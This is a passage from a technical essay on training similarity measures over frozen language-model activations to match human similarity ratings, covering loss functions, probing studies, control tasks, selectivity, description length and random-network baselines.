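If W = MᵀM, the score is the dot product of Mx and My, so linear maps are a special case.

**A small network applied to both activations.** The same network f processes each activation, and a fixed formula compares the outputs:

s(x, y) = cos(f(x), f(y)).

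The function f can make the importance of one coordinate depend on the value of another, which a linear map cannot do. For example, the number of people could affect the similarity between restaurant bookings more than the similarity between questions about history.

The most flexible form is **a network that takes both activations at once**, s(x, y) = g(x, y), where g receives x and y as one list of 2d numbers. It can compare prompts about food in one respect and prompts about travel in another. However, it no longer gives each prompt a position in a space, so a high score is weak evidence that the two activations are close.

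The table shows the number of parameters, the values that training adjusts, for activations with 4,096 coordinates. The network applied to each activation has three layers of 256 units, and the joint network has one layer of 256 units and a single output. STS-B has 5,749 rated pairs for training.

| Measure | Parameters | Parameters per training pair | Symmetric? | Gives a distance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
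| One weight per coordinate | 4,096 | 0.7 | Yes | If no weight is negative |
| Linear map to 16 dimensions | 65,536 | 11 | Yes | Yes |
| Full matrix | 16,777,216 | 2,918 | Only if W is symmetric | Only if W = MᵀM |
| Small network on each activation | 1,180,416 | 205 | Yes | With Euclidean distance between outputs |
| Network on both at once | 2,097,665 | 365 | No | No |

Only the simplest measure has fewer parameters than training pairs. Adding all of SICK and STS3k would bring the total to roughly 18,500 pairs, but the full matrix would still have about 900 parameters per pair. With that many parameters, a measure can usually fit every training rating exactly and still fail on new pairs.

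### Symmetry and distance

A distance has to be symmetric, obey the detour rule and be zero only between identical points. A linear map can break the last condition by sending two different activations to the same point, as it did with A and B. This is acceptable here because we want exact paraphrases to have a distance of zero.

Cosine is symmetric, but 1 − cosine breaks the detour rule. For vectors at 0°, 45° and 90°, the distance from the first to the last is 1, but the two steps through the middle vector are only 0.29 each. The angle itself satisfies the rule.

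Averaging g(x, y) and g(y, x) makes the joint network symmetric. This does no harm on STS-B, but modeling asymmetric judgments, like those Tversky described, requires an unrestricted W or separate networks for the two inputs. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes ColBERT, a search system that uses separate encoders for the query and the candidate passage, so its scores depend on their order.

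### What to train the measure on

Training lowers a loss, a number that is large when the measure's scores disagree with the data. A different loss suits each kind of human judgment.

**Regression on ratings.** The simplest loss adds up the squared errors, usually with a penalty on large weights:

loss = Σᵢ (s(xᵢ, yᵢ) − ratingᵢ)² + λ Σₖ wₖ².

A larger λ keeps the weights smaller, and researchers choose λ by testing on pairs outside the training set. Regression uses all the information in a rating, but it penalizes a measure that ranks every pair correctly if its scores are on a slightly different scale from the ratings.

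**Ranking.** If people rated pair p above pair q, the loss can be log(1 + e^(s_q − s_p)), which is close to zero when the measure's score for p, s_p, is well above its score for q, s_q. The 5,749 training pairs in STS-B give about 16.5 million such comparisons, but these all come from the same human ratings. *Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) trains on the whole ranking, using a version of Spearman correlation smoothed to have a usable gradient.

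**Triplets.** When a person decides whether b or c is more similar to a, the measure predicts the choice with

P(b) = 1 / (1 + e^(s(a, c) − s(a, b))),

and the loss is −log of the probability it gave to the person's actual answer. In the three-coordinate example, the weights (1, 2, 0) predict with a probability of 0.98 that people will choose the paraphrase over the carpentry request. The unweighted dot product puts the probability at about one in nine million. For odd-one-out choices, the probability that a and b stay together is

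e^s(a, b) / (e^s(a, b) + e^s(a, c) + e^s(b, c)),

which is 0.96 for the booking request and its paraphrase with the same weights.

**Contrastive learning from paraphrases.** This method needs no ratings. It takes a batch of prompts x₁, …, x_N with one paraphrase each, y₁, …, y_N, and trains the measure to match them up:

lossᵢ = −log [ e^(s(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / Σⱼ e^(s(xᵢ, yⱼ)/τ) ].

The constant τ controls how strongly the closest wrong matches count. Chatbots can write as many paraphrases as needed, so there could be enough data to train the larger measures with contrastive learning. But this only trains a measure to score paraphrases as more similar than other prompts, not to score how similar two different requests are.

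The batch also has to include wrong matches that keep the topic and most of the words but change the request. If every other prompt has a different topic, topic alone identifies the paraphrase, so the weights (1, 0, 0) can solve the task. But those weights give the booking request the same score with its paraphrase as with the carpentry request.

### Keeping the language model fixed

All of these losses can also train the language model itself. Reimers and Gurevych built Sentence-BERT this way in 2019. They passed two sentences through the same copy of BERT, compared the resulting vectors and adjusted BERT's weights to improve the comparison. Zheng and colleagues cite SimCSE, which trains an encoder with a contrastive loss, as another example.

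Such fine-tuning is a good way to build a tool for comparing sentences, but it changes the activations we wanted to study. It could turn A, B and C into (1, 1, 0), (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0). Plain cosine would then be 1 for the booking and its paraphrase and 0 for the booking and the carpentry request, although cosine on the original activations ranked the two pairs the other way round. Fine-tuned encoders can also learn from far more data than any set of human ratings provides. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026) uses an encoder with 110 million parameters, trained on more than a billion sentence pairs.

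A researcher can keep the language model fixed by running each prompt through it once, saving the activations and training the measure on the saved copies. Training also takes little compute this way, because the language model doesn't have to run again.

The saved activations usually need standardising before training. In *Lost in State Space*, anisotropy in the activations of a fixed Mamba model caused small networks trained on them to become unstable immediately unless the activations were normalised first.

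### The method was first tried on images

Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2017), in *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations*, introduced the version with one weight per coordinate. Psychologists had long fitted weights to lists of features, but they also had to find the features. Peterson and colleagues took the features from image-recognition networks and learned only the weights. They credit Gershman and Tenenbaum with a similar method that used a full matrix, but chose one weight per coordinate because it needs less data.

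They collected 120 photographs in each of six domains, such as animals and furniture, and had ten people rate the similarity of each of the 7,140 pairs within a domain from 0 to 10. They then fitted the weights by regression with a penalty and tested them on pairs left out of training.

The table gives the results for VGG, the network that matched people best. R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that a measure accounts for. In the last column, no image appears in both the training and the test pairs.

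| Domain | Raw R² | Fitted R² | Fitted R², new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Automobiles | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Various | 0.37 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Fruits | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| Vegetables | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| Furniture | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.35 |

Fitting raised the average R² from 0.37 to 0.68. With new images the average was 0.49, so more than half of the improvement depended on having seen the same images in other pairs. Peterson and colleagues also shuffled the activation data so that it no longer matched the ratings. R² then stayed below 0.01, so the thousands of weights could not predict held-out ratings from arbitrary numbers.

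The weights transferred poorly between domains. Weights learned from animals had an R² of 0.02 on furniture, compared with 0.19 for the raw activations. This makes sense if only some features' importance can be learned from each domain. For example, it is hard to learn from photographs of animals how much the shape of a chair's legs should count.

Training on several domains at once seemed to solve this. Peterson and colleagues report that weights fitted to five domains predicted the sixth with an R² of 0.53 to 0.63. Oddly, the R² for fruits was 0.63, higher than the 0.53 for weights trained on fruits themselves, and the lowest R² came from leaving out animals, the easiest domain. We would expect this pattern if the figures measured the fit to the five training domains rather than to the sixth, so they are weak evidence of transfer.

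A separate experiment gives better evidence that the weights generalize within a domain. Peterson and colleagues applied them to 120 new images per domain, grouped the images by similarity and asked people to learn the groups by trial and error. People learned groups based on the fitted similarities more easily than groups based on the raw similarities.

#### Full matrices and triplets

In *Transforming Neural Network Visual Representations to Predict Human Judgments of Similarity*, Attarian, Roads and Mozer (2020) objected that the coordinates of VGG's final vector are arbitrary, since the classifier would work equally well with a rotated version. They therefore saw little reason to weight each coordinate separately. They compared several similarity measures on 112,784 human choices about which of two bird photographs was more similar to a third.

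Plain dot products predicted 67.8% of the choices, the method of Peterson and colleagues predicted 78.0%, and the best new measure predicted 90.3%. A symmetric matrix did better than one weight per coordinate, and an unrestricted matrix did better still. Attarian and colleagues link the unrestricted matrix's advantage over the symmetric one to the asymmetry that Tversky found. They also found that forbidding negative weights slightly improved the measure with one weight per coordinate.

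The largest matrix had about 185 parameters per training choice, but its accuracy on held-out choices did not drop. The parameter count is misleading because the dataset has only 208 photographs. The matrix therefore scores just 43,264 ordered pairs, fewer than the roughly 90,000 training choices. Accuracy fell on new photographs, although the measures ranked in the same order. Sentence datasets offer less protection against overfitting because most of their sentences appear in only one or a few pairs.

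#### Staying close to the original activations

A similarity measure can come to agree with people by discarding much of the structure in the original representations. In *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments*, Muttenthaler, Linhardt and colleagues (2023) fitted linear maps to 4.7 million odd-one-out choices about 1,854 kinds of object. With an ordinary penalty on large weights, only 12.2% of test images had the same nearest neighbour before and after the map was applied. The map also made the representations less useful for other tasks, such as learning a new category from a few examples.

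The ordinary penalty, λ‖W‖², pulls every weight towards zero. Muttenthaler and colleagues replaced it with

λ · min over α of ‖W − αI‖²,

where I is the matrix that leaves vectors unchanged. This pulls the map towards a uniform rescaling, which would leave all cosines as they were. With this penalty, 73.7% of images kept their nearest neighbour. Adding a further loss for changes to local neighbourhoods raised the figure to 76.3% and improved performance on the other tasks, while agreement with people fell only slightly.

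Their choices came from random triplets of objects, which mostly test broad categories such as animal or vehicle. Training a map on these choices does little to preserve finer differences, such as the difference between two kinds of tree. Random sentence pairs would create the same problem because they mostly differ in topic. The second penalty also helps answer the question about prompts. The larger λ can be without making the fit much worse, the closer the original cosines already were to human judgment.

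### From structural probes to sentence similarity

The use of a low-rank map on language models came from research on grammar. In 2019, Hewitt and Manning introduced the structural probe, a linear map trained so that distances between word activations after mapping match distances in the sentence's grammatical tree. In "The dog near the cats barks", "barks" should be closer to "dog" than to "cats", even though "cats" is the adjacent word. *Exploring the Role of BERT Token Representations to Explain Sentence Probing Results* (2021) summarises the result as showing that some linear subspace approximately encodes all the tree distances. Other researchers found a similar map for word senses.

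Diego-Simón and colleagues extended the method to relations described in a text, such as family ties, metro lines and the positions of objects. In their map for Llama-3.1-8B, the distance between two entities represents how closely they are related, and the direction represents the type of relation. The ranking of distances had a correlation of about 0.8 with the true ranking in layers 12 to 15, compared with close to 0 in a copy of the model with random weights. Performance fell as the descriptions included more entities.

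These probes compare words within one text. Nikolaev and Padó (2023), in *Investigating semantic subspaces of Transformer sentence embeddings through linear structural probing*, compared whole sentences, which makes their study the closest existing test of the present question. They converted the STS-B ratings into differences between 0 and 1, and fitted a linear map M to minimise

(‖Mx − My‖ − difference)².

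They fitted a separate map for every layer and for a range of sizes, from two dimensions to the full length of the activation, and kept the language models fixed. They trained on 5,749 pairs, used another 1,500 to decide when to stop, and averaged the scores on 1,379 test pairs over ten runs. The table compares the best Spearman correlations with and without a fitted map.

| Model | No map | Fitted map | Best number of dimensions | Best layer |
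|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0.58 | 0.77 | 64–128 | 18–22 of 24 |
| BERT-large | 0.58 | 0.71 | 64 | 22–24 of 24 |
| T5-large (encoder) | 0.54 | 0.74 | 128–256 | 24 of 24 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.35 | 0.57 | 16 | 36 of 36 |
| Llama 7B | 0.43 | 0.58 | 16 | 11 of 32 |
| OPT-30B | 0.49 | 0.56 | 8 | 48 of 48 |

A fitted map raised every model's score, so the activations contained information about similarity that plain Euclidean distance did not capture. The last three models in the table, which predict the next token as current chatbots do, scored lowest. Even with a fitted map, they scored below averaged word vectors, which scored 0.69.

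The readout may be the reason. Nikolaev and Padó describe taking the last token's activation for these models, although the caption to their results mentions averaged tokens, and either could be a poor readout. With the one-word template, LLaMA3.1-8B averaged 0.73 without any fitting, so a better readout seems to help more than a linear map on a bad one.

Larger maps often did worse than small ones. At layer 11 of Llama 7B, the score was 0.58 with 16 dimensions, 0.49 with 128 and 0.31 with 256. With all 4,096 dimensions it was 0.29, below the 0.34 for activations without any map. A shortage of data may partly explain this, but the training procedure probably contributed too. A large map can do everything a small one can, and in several models large maps scored almost the same as no map. Training may have stopped before these maps had moved far from their random starting values, which roughly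 preserve the original distances. A penalty that favours simple maps, or a better starting point, might have prevented the drop.

Model size mattered little, except in the OPT family, where the smallest model did best. The best layer varied. In Llama models, the scores rose towards the middle layers, fell, and then rose again at the end, while most OPT models had two such dips.

Nikolaev and Padó also trained maps on triplets of a sentence, a second sentence that follows from it and a third that contradicts it. The aim was to place the first sentence closer to the second than to the third. On the MNLI dataset, the best map for OPT-30B succeeded in 91% of cases. This is encouraging for separating opposite requests such as "Book my usual table" and "Cancel my usual table", but a map could also succeed by placing any sentence that sounds like a denial far from everything else. On ANLI, a dataset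 with deliberately difficult examples, the best accuracy was only 70%.

For these triplets, the best maps on MNLI had at least 128 dimensions, whereas for similarity ratings the best maps for the next-token models had 8 to 16. Larger maps may have done better here because the training set was much larger, with 261,775 triplets. But with a loss based on cosine, using more than 16 dimensions didn't improve results for any model. The best number of dimensions therefore depends on the data and the loss, and doesn't measure how many directions a model uses for meaning.

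### Newer models and trained readouts

*Improving LLM Final Representations with Inter-Layer Geometry* (Ulanovski, Blyachman and Bechler-Speicher, 2026) trains a similarity measure on activations from every layer instead of a single vector. The method averages the token activations within each layer. A small network then passes information between the resulting vectors and combines them into one vector per sentence. In the main version, called Cayley-Encoder, each layer's vector is directly linked to only four others. Training adjusts the network to bring the cosines between sentence vectors closer to the STS-B ratings, while the language model stays fixed.

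The table gives Spearman correlations on the STS-B test set. The first two columns of scores involve no training.

| Model | Last layer | Best single layer | Small network on last layer | Cayley-Encoder, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.56 |
| Gemma2-2B | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.62 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.63 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.59 |

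Training a network on the last layer improved results slightly for two models and worsened them for the other two. In every model, choosing a better layer worked better than training on the last one. Cayley-Encoder improved on the best single layer by 0.02 to 0.09, with about as many parameters as the network on the last layer. The information from other layers therefore mattered more than the added flexibility of the measure. Each figure comes from a single run, so the smaller differences may not be reliable.

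Cayley-Encoder also worked on several datasets it was not trained on. For Llama3-8B, its correlation on STS 2014 was 0.70, compared with 0.55 for the best single layer. But on BIOSSES, a set of biomedical sentences, its correlation was only 0.55, compared with 0.73 for the best single layer, and it also did worse than the best single layer for the other three models. As with the photographs of animals and furniture, training on people's ratings of one kind of material can make the measure worse on another.

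Ulanovski and colleagues also tried LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adds a small number of trainable weights inside the model. On STS-B, it scored slightly higher than Cayley-Encoder with Llama3-8B (0.65) but slightly lower with Pythia-410M and Gemma2-2B. At least with this much data, changing the model had no clear advantage over combining its existing activations.

#### Learning how to combine tokens

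The readout can be part of the training too. Mantri, Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Improved Sentence Representations using Token Graphs*, argue that an average treats tokens as unrelated items and can lose the effect of "not" on "good". Their method, GLOT, works in three steps:

1. Link any two tokens in the sentence whose activations have a cosine above a threshold.
2. Let linked tokens update each other's vectors through a small network.
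3. Compute a weighted average, with weights that the method learns.

With the models' weights frozen, GLOT raised the STS-B correlation over plain averaging from 0.75 to 0.84 for BERT and from 0.56 to 0.76 for SmolLM2. In a test where 90% of the tokens were random distractors, its accuracy stayed above 97% while the simpler readouts failed. This could help with long prompts, where a few words often determine the request.

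The scores are not comparable with those for Cayley-Encoder. Mantri and colleagues report 0.79 with plain averaging on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, far above the 0.46 that Ulanovski and colleagues found for the last layer of a Llama model with 8 billion. Mantri and colleagues also train a small component for each task, which may have raised even their scores for plain averaging.

A trained readout leaves the model unchanged but makes the result harder to interpret. GLOT can compute relations between tokens whose information the model never combined in one activation. A high score would then show that the information was somewhere in the prompt's activations, which is a weaker claim than that similar prompts have similar activations.

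#### Five dimensions for prepositions

Small linear measures can do well when the question is narrow. *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026) studies how similar people find the spatial relations expressed by prepositions such as "on" and "in". People sorted 30 example sentences. The cosine similarity between standardised activations matched their sorting poorly, but the dot product after a linear map to five dimensions reached a Spearman correlation of 0.78.

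Thirty sentences form only 435 pairs, and all concern spatial relations, so the five dimensions may not work for sentences about other subjects. But the people sorting the cards had a clear respect in which to compare the sentences, and STS-B does not specify one. A measure for prompts might likewise need less data if people rated similarity in one respect at a time, such as the task requested. None of the sentence similarity studies described here combined such ratings with the activation at the end of a one-word template.

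## What a trained measure's success shows about the model

Suppose that a similarity measure, trained on saved activations, predicts human ratings well for prompts that were not in its training data. This seems to show that the language model represents similar prompts similarly. The argument has four steps:

1. The measure predicts human ratings of new pairs.
2. It receives nothing about the prompts except their activations.
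3. So the activations contain the information needed to predict the ratings.
4. So the model represents similar prompts similarly.

Steps 1 and 2 support step 3, provided that the test prompts themselves are new, not just their pairings. If the test prompts also occur in training pairs, a measure can predict ratings partly by learning which prompts get low ratings with almost any partner.

Step 4 doesn't follow from step 3. Suppose the model gives four prompts these activations:

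- Booking request: (1, 1)
- Its paraphrase: (−1, −1)
- Carpentry request: (1, −1)
- Paraphrase of the carpentry request: (−1, 1)

Multiplying the two entries gives 1 for both booking requests and −1 for both carpentry requests. A small network can learn this multiplication and then match people's similarity judgments perfectly. But each request is 2.83 away from its paraphrase and only 2 away from the prompts that ask for something else, so the similarity exists only in the network's output.

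The argument therefore needs a further premise, that the measure is too simple to have created the similarity itself.

### Activations contain almost everything about the text

Without that premise, the argument would apply equally to any encoding from which the text can be recovered. The raters saw only the text, so whatever led to their ratings is in the text, and therefore in any such encoding. Hewitt and Liang (2019) point out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* that a powerful enough probe with enough training data can learn any task from such a lossless encoding.

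Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that the activations of next-token models are almost always lossless. Their proof treats the activations as a smooth function of the model's weights. For any two different prompts, either every setting of the weights produces identical last-token activations, or the settings that do so form a set with zero volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by showing how to construct weights that give the two prompts different activations. Random starting weights therefore almost surely fall outside the zero-volume set, and training by gradient descent almost surely keeps them outside it.

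Nikolaou and colleagues also compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.620 apart in the last. Their recovery algorithm, which tries candidate tokens at each position until the activation matches, recovered every token of 100 twenty-token prompts from GPT-2 Small's activations. It needs the activations at all positions, and they leave efficient recovery from the last token alone to future work. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension of the proof to the model's output probabilities, so these also determine the prompt.

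The theorem assumes exact numbers, but computers round them. Von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, found no identical activations in Llama-3 and Qwen models at full precision or after rounding to 8 bits, but found a few after rounding to 4 bits. The pairs hardest to separate became even harder to separate as prompts got longer.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, had already worked out what losslessness means for probes. Let S be the prompts, R their activations and T the human rating. The mutual information I(T; R) is the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T. Since the model computes R from S, R cannot contain more information about T than S does. If S is recoverable from R, R cannot contain less either, so

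I(T; R) = I(T; S).

Step 3 is therefore true before anyone trains a measure. It is true even of a model with random weights, because the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues covers untrained models.

But in practice training data is limited. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) makes a related point about recovering prompts, where only one answer is correct but it is hard to compute efficiently. A measure trained on the few ratings in STS-B could not learn the meanings of English words from an arbitrary code, but it could still detect which words two sentences share. Success with few ratings is therefore good evidence only on pairs where the shared words don't reveal how similar the sentences are.

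### Linear maps and their limits

Restricting the measure to a linear map rules out the trick with multiplication. In the example, both pairs of paraphrases have their midpoint at (0, 0), and a linear map sends midpoints to midpoints, so a map that merged each request with its paraphrase would put all four prompts at the same point. A linear map can only rotate, stretch, shrink or drop directions. If it succeeds on new prompts, similar prompts must already have been close along some directions.

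Those directions may be a very small part of the activation. In Qwen3-8B, for example, a linear map could succeed using only the 2% of the variance outside the two dominant directions. The claim that similar prompts are close "along some directions" is weaker than the claim that they are close, and it gets weaker the more stretching is allowed.

Requiring a probe to be linear can also be too strict. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word that each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. A small network was right 92.3% of the time, and a simpler bilinear probe was right 89.0% of the time. The representations apparently contained some of the information in a form that the bilinear probe could not use.

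### Control tasks and selectivity

Whether a measure is simple enough depends on the data as well as its formula, so Hewitt and Liang tested simplicity directly. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. They then made a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. A word keeps its tag in every sentence, so a probe can do well on new sentences only by memorising which word has which tag. They define

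selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes do equally well on real tags, but the large network does almost as well on random tags. Its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is therefore weak evidence that ELMo's activations are organised by part of speech. Even the linear probe memorised many of the random tags, so using a linear probe does not guarantee that high accuracy reflects how the activations are organised.

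#### Arbitrary similarities for pairs of prompts

The obvious control for a similarity measure is to shuffle the ratings. Peterson and colleagues broke the link between activations and ratings in a similar way, and *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) shuffles numerical targets ten times and averages the errors. It then reports

error reduction = 1 − (error on the real task / error on the control task).

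This is a useful baseline, but shuffling destroys every pattern. Even a measure with unlimited memory would score about zero on new pairs, so the control cannot reveal how much a measure is able to memorise. The arbitrary similarities have to be consistent, like Hewitt and Liang's random tags. One way to do this is:

1. Give each prompt a random point in a space of, say, five dimensions.
2. Rank all pairs of prompts by the cosine between their points.
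3. Give the highest human rating to the top pair, the second highest to the next pair, and so on.
4. Train the measure on some pairs and test it on other pairs of the same prompts.

If the booking request happens to be assigned almost the same point as "How do I boil an egg?", the two will have nearly the same similarity to every other prompt. A measure can predict these arbitrary ratings only by memorising each prompt's point. Selectivity is the Spearman correlation for real ratings minus the correlation for arbitrary ones, with the same split of pairs for both. Suppose a linear map scores 0.75 on real ratings and 0.15 on arbitrary ones, while a network scores 0.80 and 0.70. Selectivity is 0.60 for the linear map and 0.10 for the network, so the network's extra 0.05 on real ratings would be little evidence about the model.

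This control needs prompts that occur in many pairs, which STS-B doesn't provide. Giving each word a random point and averaging the points over each sentence would avoid this problem, but the result wouldn't be arbitrary, because sentences that share words would get similar averages. Stankevičius and Lukoševičius found that such averages can match human ratings nearly as well as BERT.

A control can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict which activations from a chain of reasoning will work when copied into another run. Activations from earlier positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To control for this, the paper shuffles the labels only among activations from the same position. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284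 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.263 for Qwen2.5-7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. For pairs of prompts, the most likely shortcut is word overlap, so the equivalent control would shuffle ratings among pairs with the same overlap.

#### Memorising random trees

*Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* is the closest precedent for similarity measures because it applies a control task to maps that predict distances. These probes had to reproduce distances and depths in randomly generated trees as well as in real structures, such as grammatical trees. The table gives Spearman correlations for BERT-large at the best layer. The scores for random trees come from the training data, where memorising is easiest.

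| Target | Ordinary linear map | Rotation plus one weight per direction |
|---|---|---|
| Grammatical distance | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Grammatical depth | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Random distance | 0.24 | 0.22 |
| Random depth | 0.21 | 0.14 |

Neither map memorised much. The rotated version memorised slightly less, which raised average selectivity from 0.673 to 0.713. Training it on all the tasks together raised selectivity to 0.726. The random distances also used more of the 1,024 directions, with non-zero weights on 399, compared with 189 for grammatical distance.

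A linear map trained on sentence similarity could memorise far more of its training data than these probes could, because it has fewer labels to fit. The probes had over 12,000 training sentences, each with a distance for every pair of its words, whereas STS-B has one rating per pair of sentences.

*The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* also finds that a probe needs far more dimensions to predict random tags than to predict parts of speech. At layer 4 of BERT, the probe needed 6 dimensions to come close to its best accuracy on parts of speech and 128 to do so on random tags. The difference disappeared when the task was to predict grammatical links between words, but the control version of that task has only three possible rules and may be too easy.

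#### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, even though knowing a language involves memorising a great deal about its words. They also note that the best possible probe for Hewitt and Liang's control task is a lookup table, which is an odd standard for judging probes.

In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This small gap made it look like the least selective probe, which contradicted the paper's other tests. The paper concludes that random labels don't guarantee that a probe learns the task by itself. A probe that did so should succeed whatever representations it receives.

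This objection seems right to me for comparisons between layers, because a control score depends partly on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations. In Hewitt and Liang's results, ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second gave higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0), perhaps because words are harder to identify from its activations. Selectivity is safer for comparing two measures on the same activations.

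### Charging for complexity

A measure's score doesn't reveal how much data or how many weights it needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, count both by treating training as data compression. Imagine that a sender and a receiver both have the activations, but only the sender has the labels. The sender transmits the labels in blocks, and after each block both sides train the same probe on everything sent so far. The better the probe predicts the next block, the fewer bits that block costs. With K possible labels and t₁ items in the first block, the total is

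description length = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label),

where the sum covers all later items and p(label) is the probability that the current probe gives to the correct label.

For similarity, we could round the STS-B ratings to the six values from 0 to 5. Without any learning, encoding the 5,749 training ratings would take log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits each, or about 14,900 bits in total. Suppose one measure needs 100 pairs before it gives the correct rating a probability of one half, which takes 1 bit per rating, and another needs 3,000 pairs. If neither improves further, the totals are about 5,900 and 10,500 bits, although both measures end up equally good.

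Voita and Titov used this method on ELMo with Hewitt and Liang's tasks.

| Activations | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Kilobits, real tags | Kilobits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 (embeddings) | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| Layer 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on random tags than on real ones, but the random tags took far more bits. A second method, which directly counts the bits needed for the probe's weights, gave similar results, with 85 kilobits for real tags and 470 for random ones at layer 1. The first method is easier to use, but its result can depend on the order of the data, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) averages over ten random orders.

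Description length is the most direct answer to the argument from losslessness. An arbitrary code for the text contains the same information as the activations, but a measure would need far more ratings to extract it. The description length, in bits, still depends on the kind of measure. If plain cosine is already nearly right, a measure that starts from it will need few bits, while one that starts from random weights will need more because it must first learn what cosine already captures.

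### Comparison with an untrained network

A network with the same architecture but random weights receives the same tokens, and its activations also preserve all the information in them. If a measure does equally well on this network's activations, the language model's training cannot explain the measure's success.

This baseline can be surprisingly high for sentence similarity. In *Simple and Effective Paraphrastic Similarity from Parallel Translations*, Wieting, Gimpel and colleagues (2019) gave every three-letter sequence a random vector, averaged the vectors over each sentence and compared the averages by cosine. The table shows Pearson correlations with human ratings.

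| Sentence pairs | Random vectors | Trained vectors |
|---|---|---|
| English–English | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Spanish–English | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Arabic–English | 0.02 | 0.75 |

The random vectors mostly measure shared spelling, which is common between English sentences and rare between Arabic and English ones. A correlation of 0.75 on English pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model represents meaning, while the same score on translated pairs is much stronger evidence.

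The choice of which weights to randomise also matters. *No Training Required* (2019) recommends random sentence encoders as a standard baseline and finds that much of the performance of sentence vectors comes from the trained word vectors they are built from. Randomising a model's layers but keeping its embeddings tests what the trained layers add, while randomising everything tests what training adds in total.

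*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a significance test. The title refers to a brain scan of a dead fish in which standard statistics found responses to photographs of people. The test trains the same probe on B randomised networks and computes

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1).

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or 0.048. The paper used 100 random networks to test whether probes could identify positive film reviews from BERT's averaged activations. Probes on every layer easily beat guessing, but none significantly beat the random networks. In Pythia-160M, the embeddings of place names already predicted latitude and longitude with an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to 0.38 by the final layer, so the trained layers had a smaller effect than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

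If a measure does no better on a trained model than on a random network, the information may still be present, since some of it may pass through from the embeddings. Accuracy can also hide a real difference between the two networks. In Voita and Titov's tests of parts of speech, probes on the trained and random versions of ELMo's first layer scored 97.8% and 95.7%, but encoding the labels took 192 and 294 kilobits. The gap between trained and random networks was much wider for the relations that Diego-Simón and colleagues studied, which their probe could hardly recover from a random network.

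### What should count as similar representations?

These tests don't settle how much processing is acceptable, and there are three main positions.

On the strictest view, two prompts have similar representations only if their raw vectors lie close together, so using a fitted measure changes the original question. This view suits methods that use plain distances, such as searching for similar training documents or flagging unusual inputs, because they can't use similarity that those distances don't reflect. But it doesn't easily explain why deleting a few coordinates can transform the cosines while barely changing the model's predictions. The model doesn't compare prompts by cosine, and its blocks multiply activations by weight matrices that amplify some directions more than others.

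The main argument for counting any structure that a linear map can recover is that the next block can pick it out in a single step, so it is readily available to the model. This position explains why small maps improve agreement with people so much and why random labels need more dimensions. It doesn't explain why linearity should be the exact boundary, since the model also computes non-linear functions.

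Pimentel and colleagues defend the most permissive position, that any information a probe can recover from a representation counts as encoded in it. They therefore recommend using the best probe available. On this view, a weak probe's failure proves little because a better probe might succeed. But by the same standard, a trained model, an untrained one and the text itself all count as encoding the same information. Pimentel and colleagues accept this, and write that a perfect probe would teach us about language and not about the representations. They suggest that future work should study how easily a probe can extract information.

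Ease of extraction is the most useful standard here because it treats similarity as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. If plain cosine similarity matches human similarity ratings, the representations are similar under all three positions. If a small linear map trained on a few hundred ratings is needed, the claim of similarity is weaker but still informative. If only a large network succeeds, and it also learns arbitrary similarities, the result provides almost no evidence about how the model arranges its prompts.

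### When the measure fails

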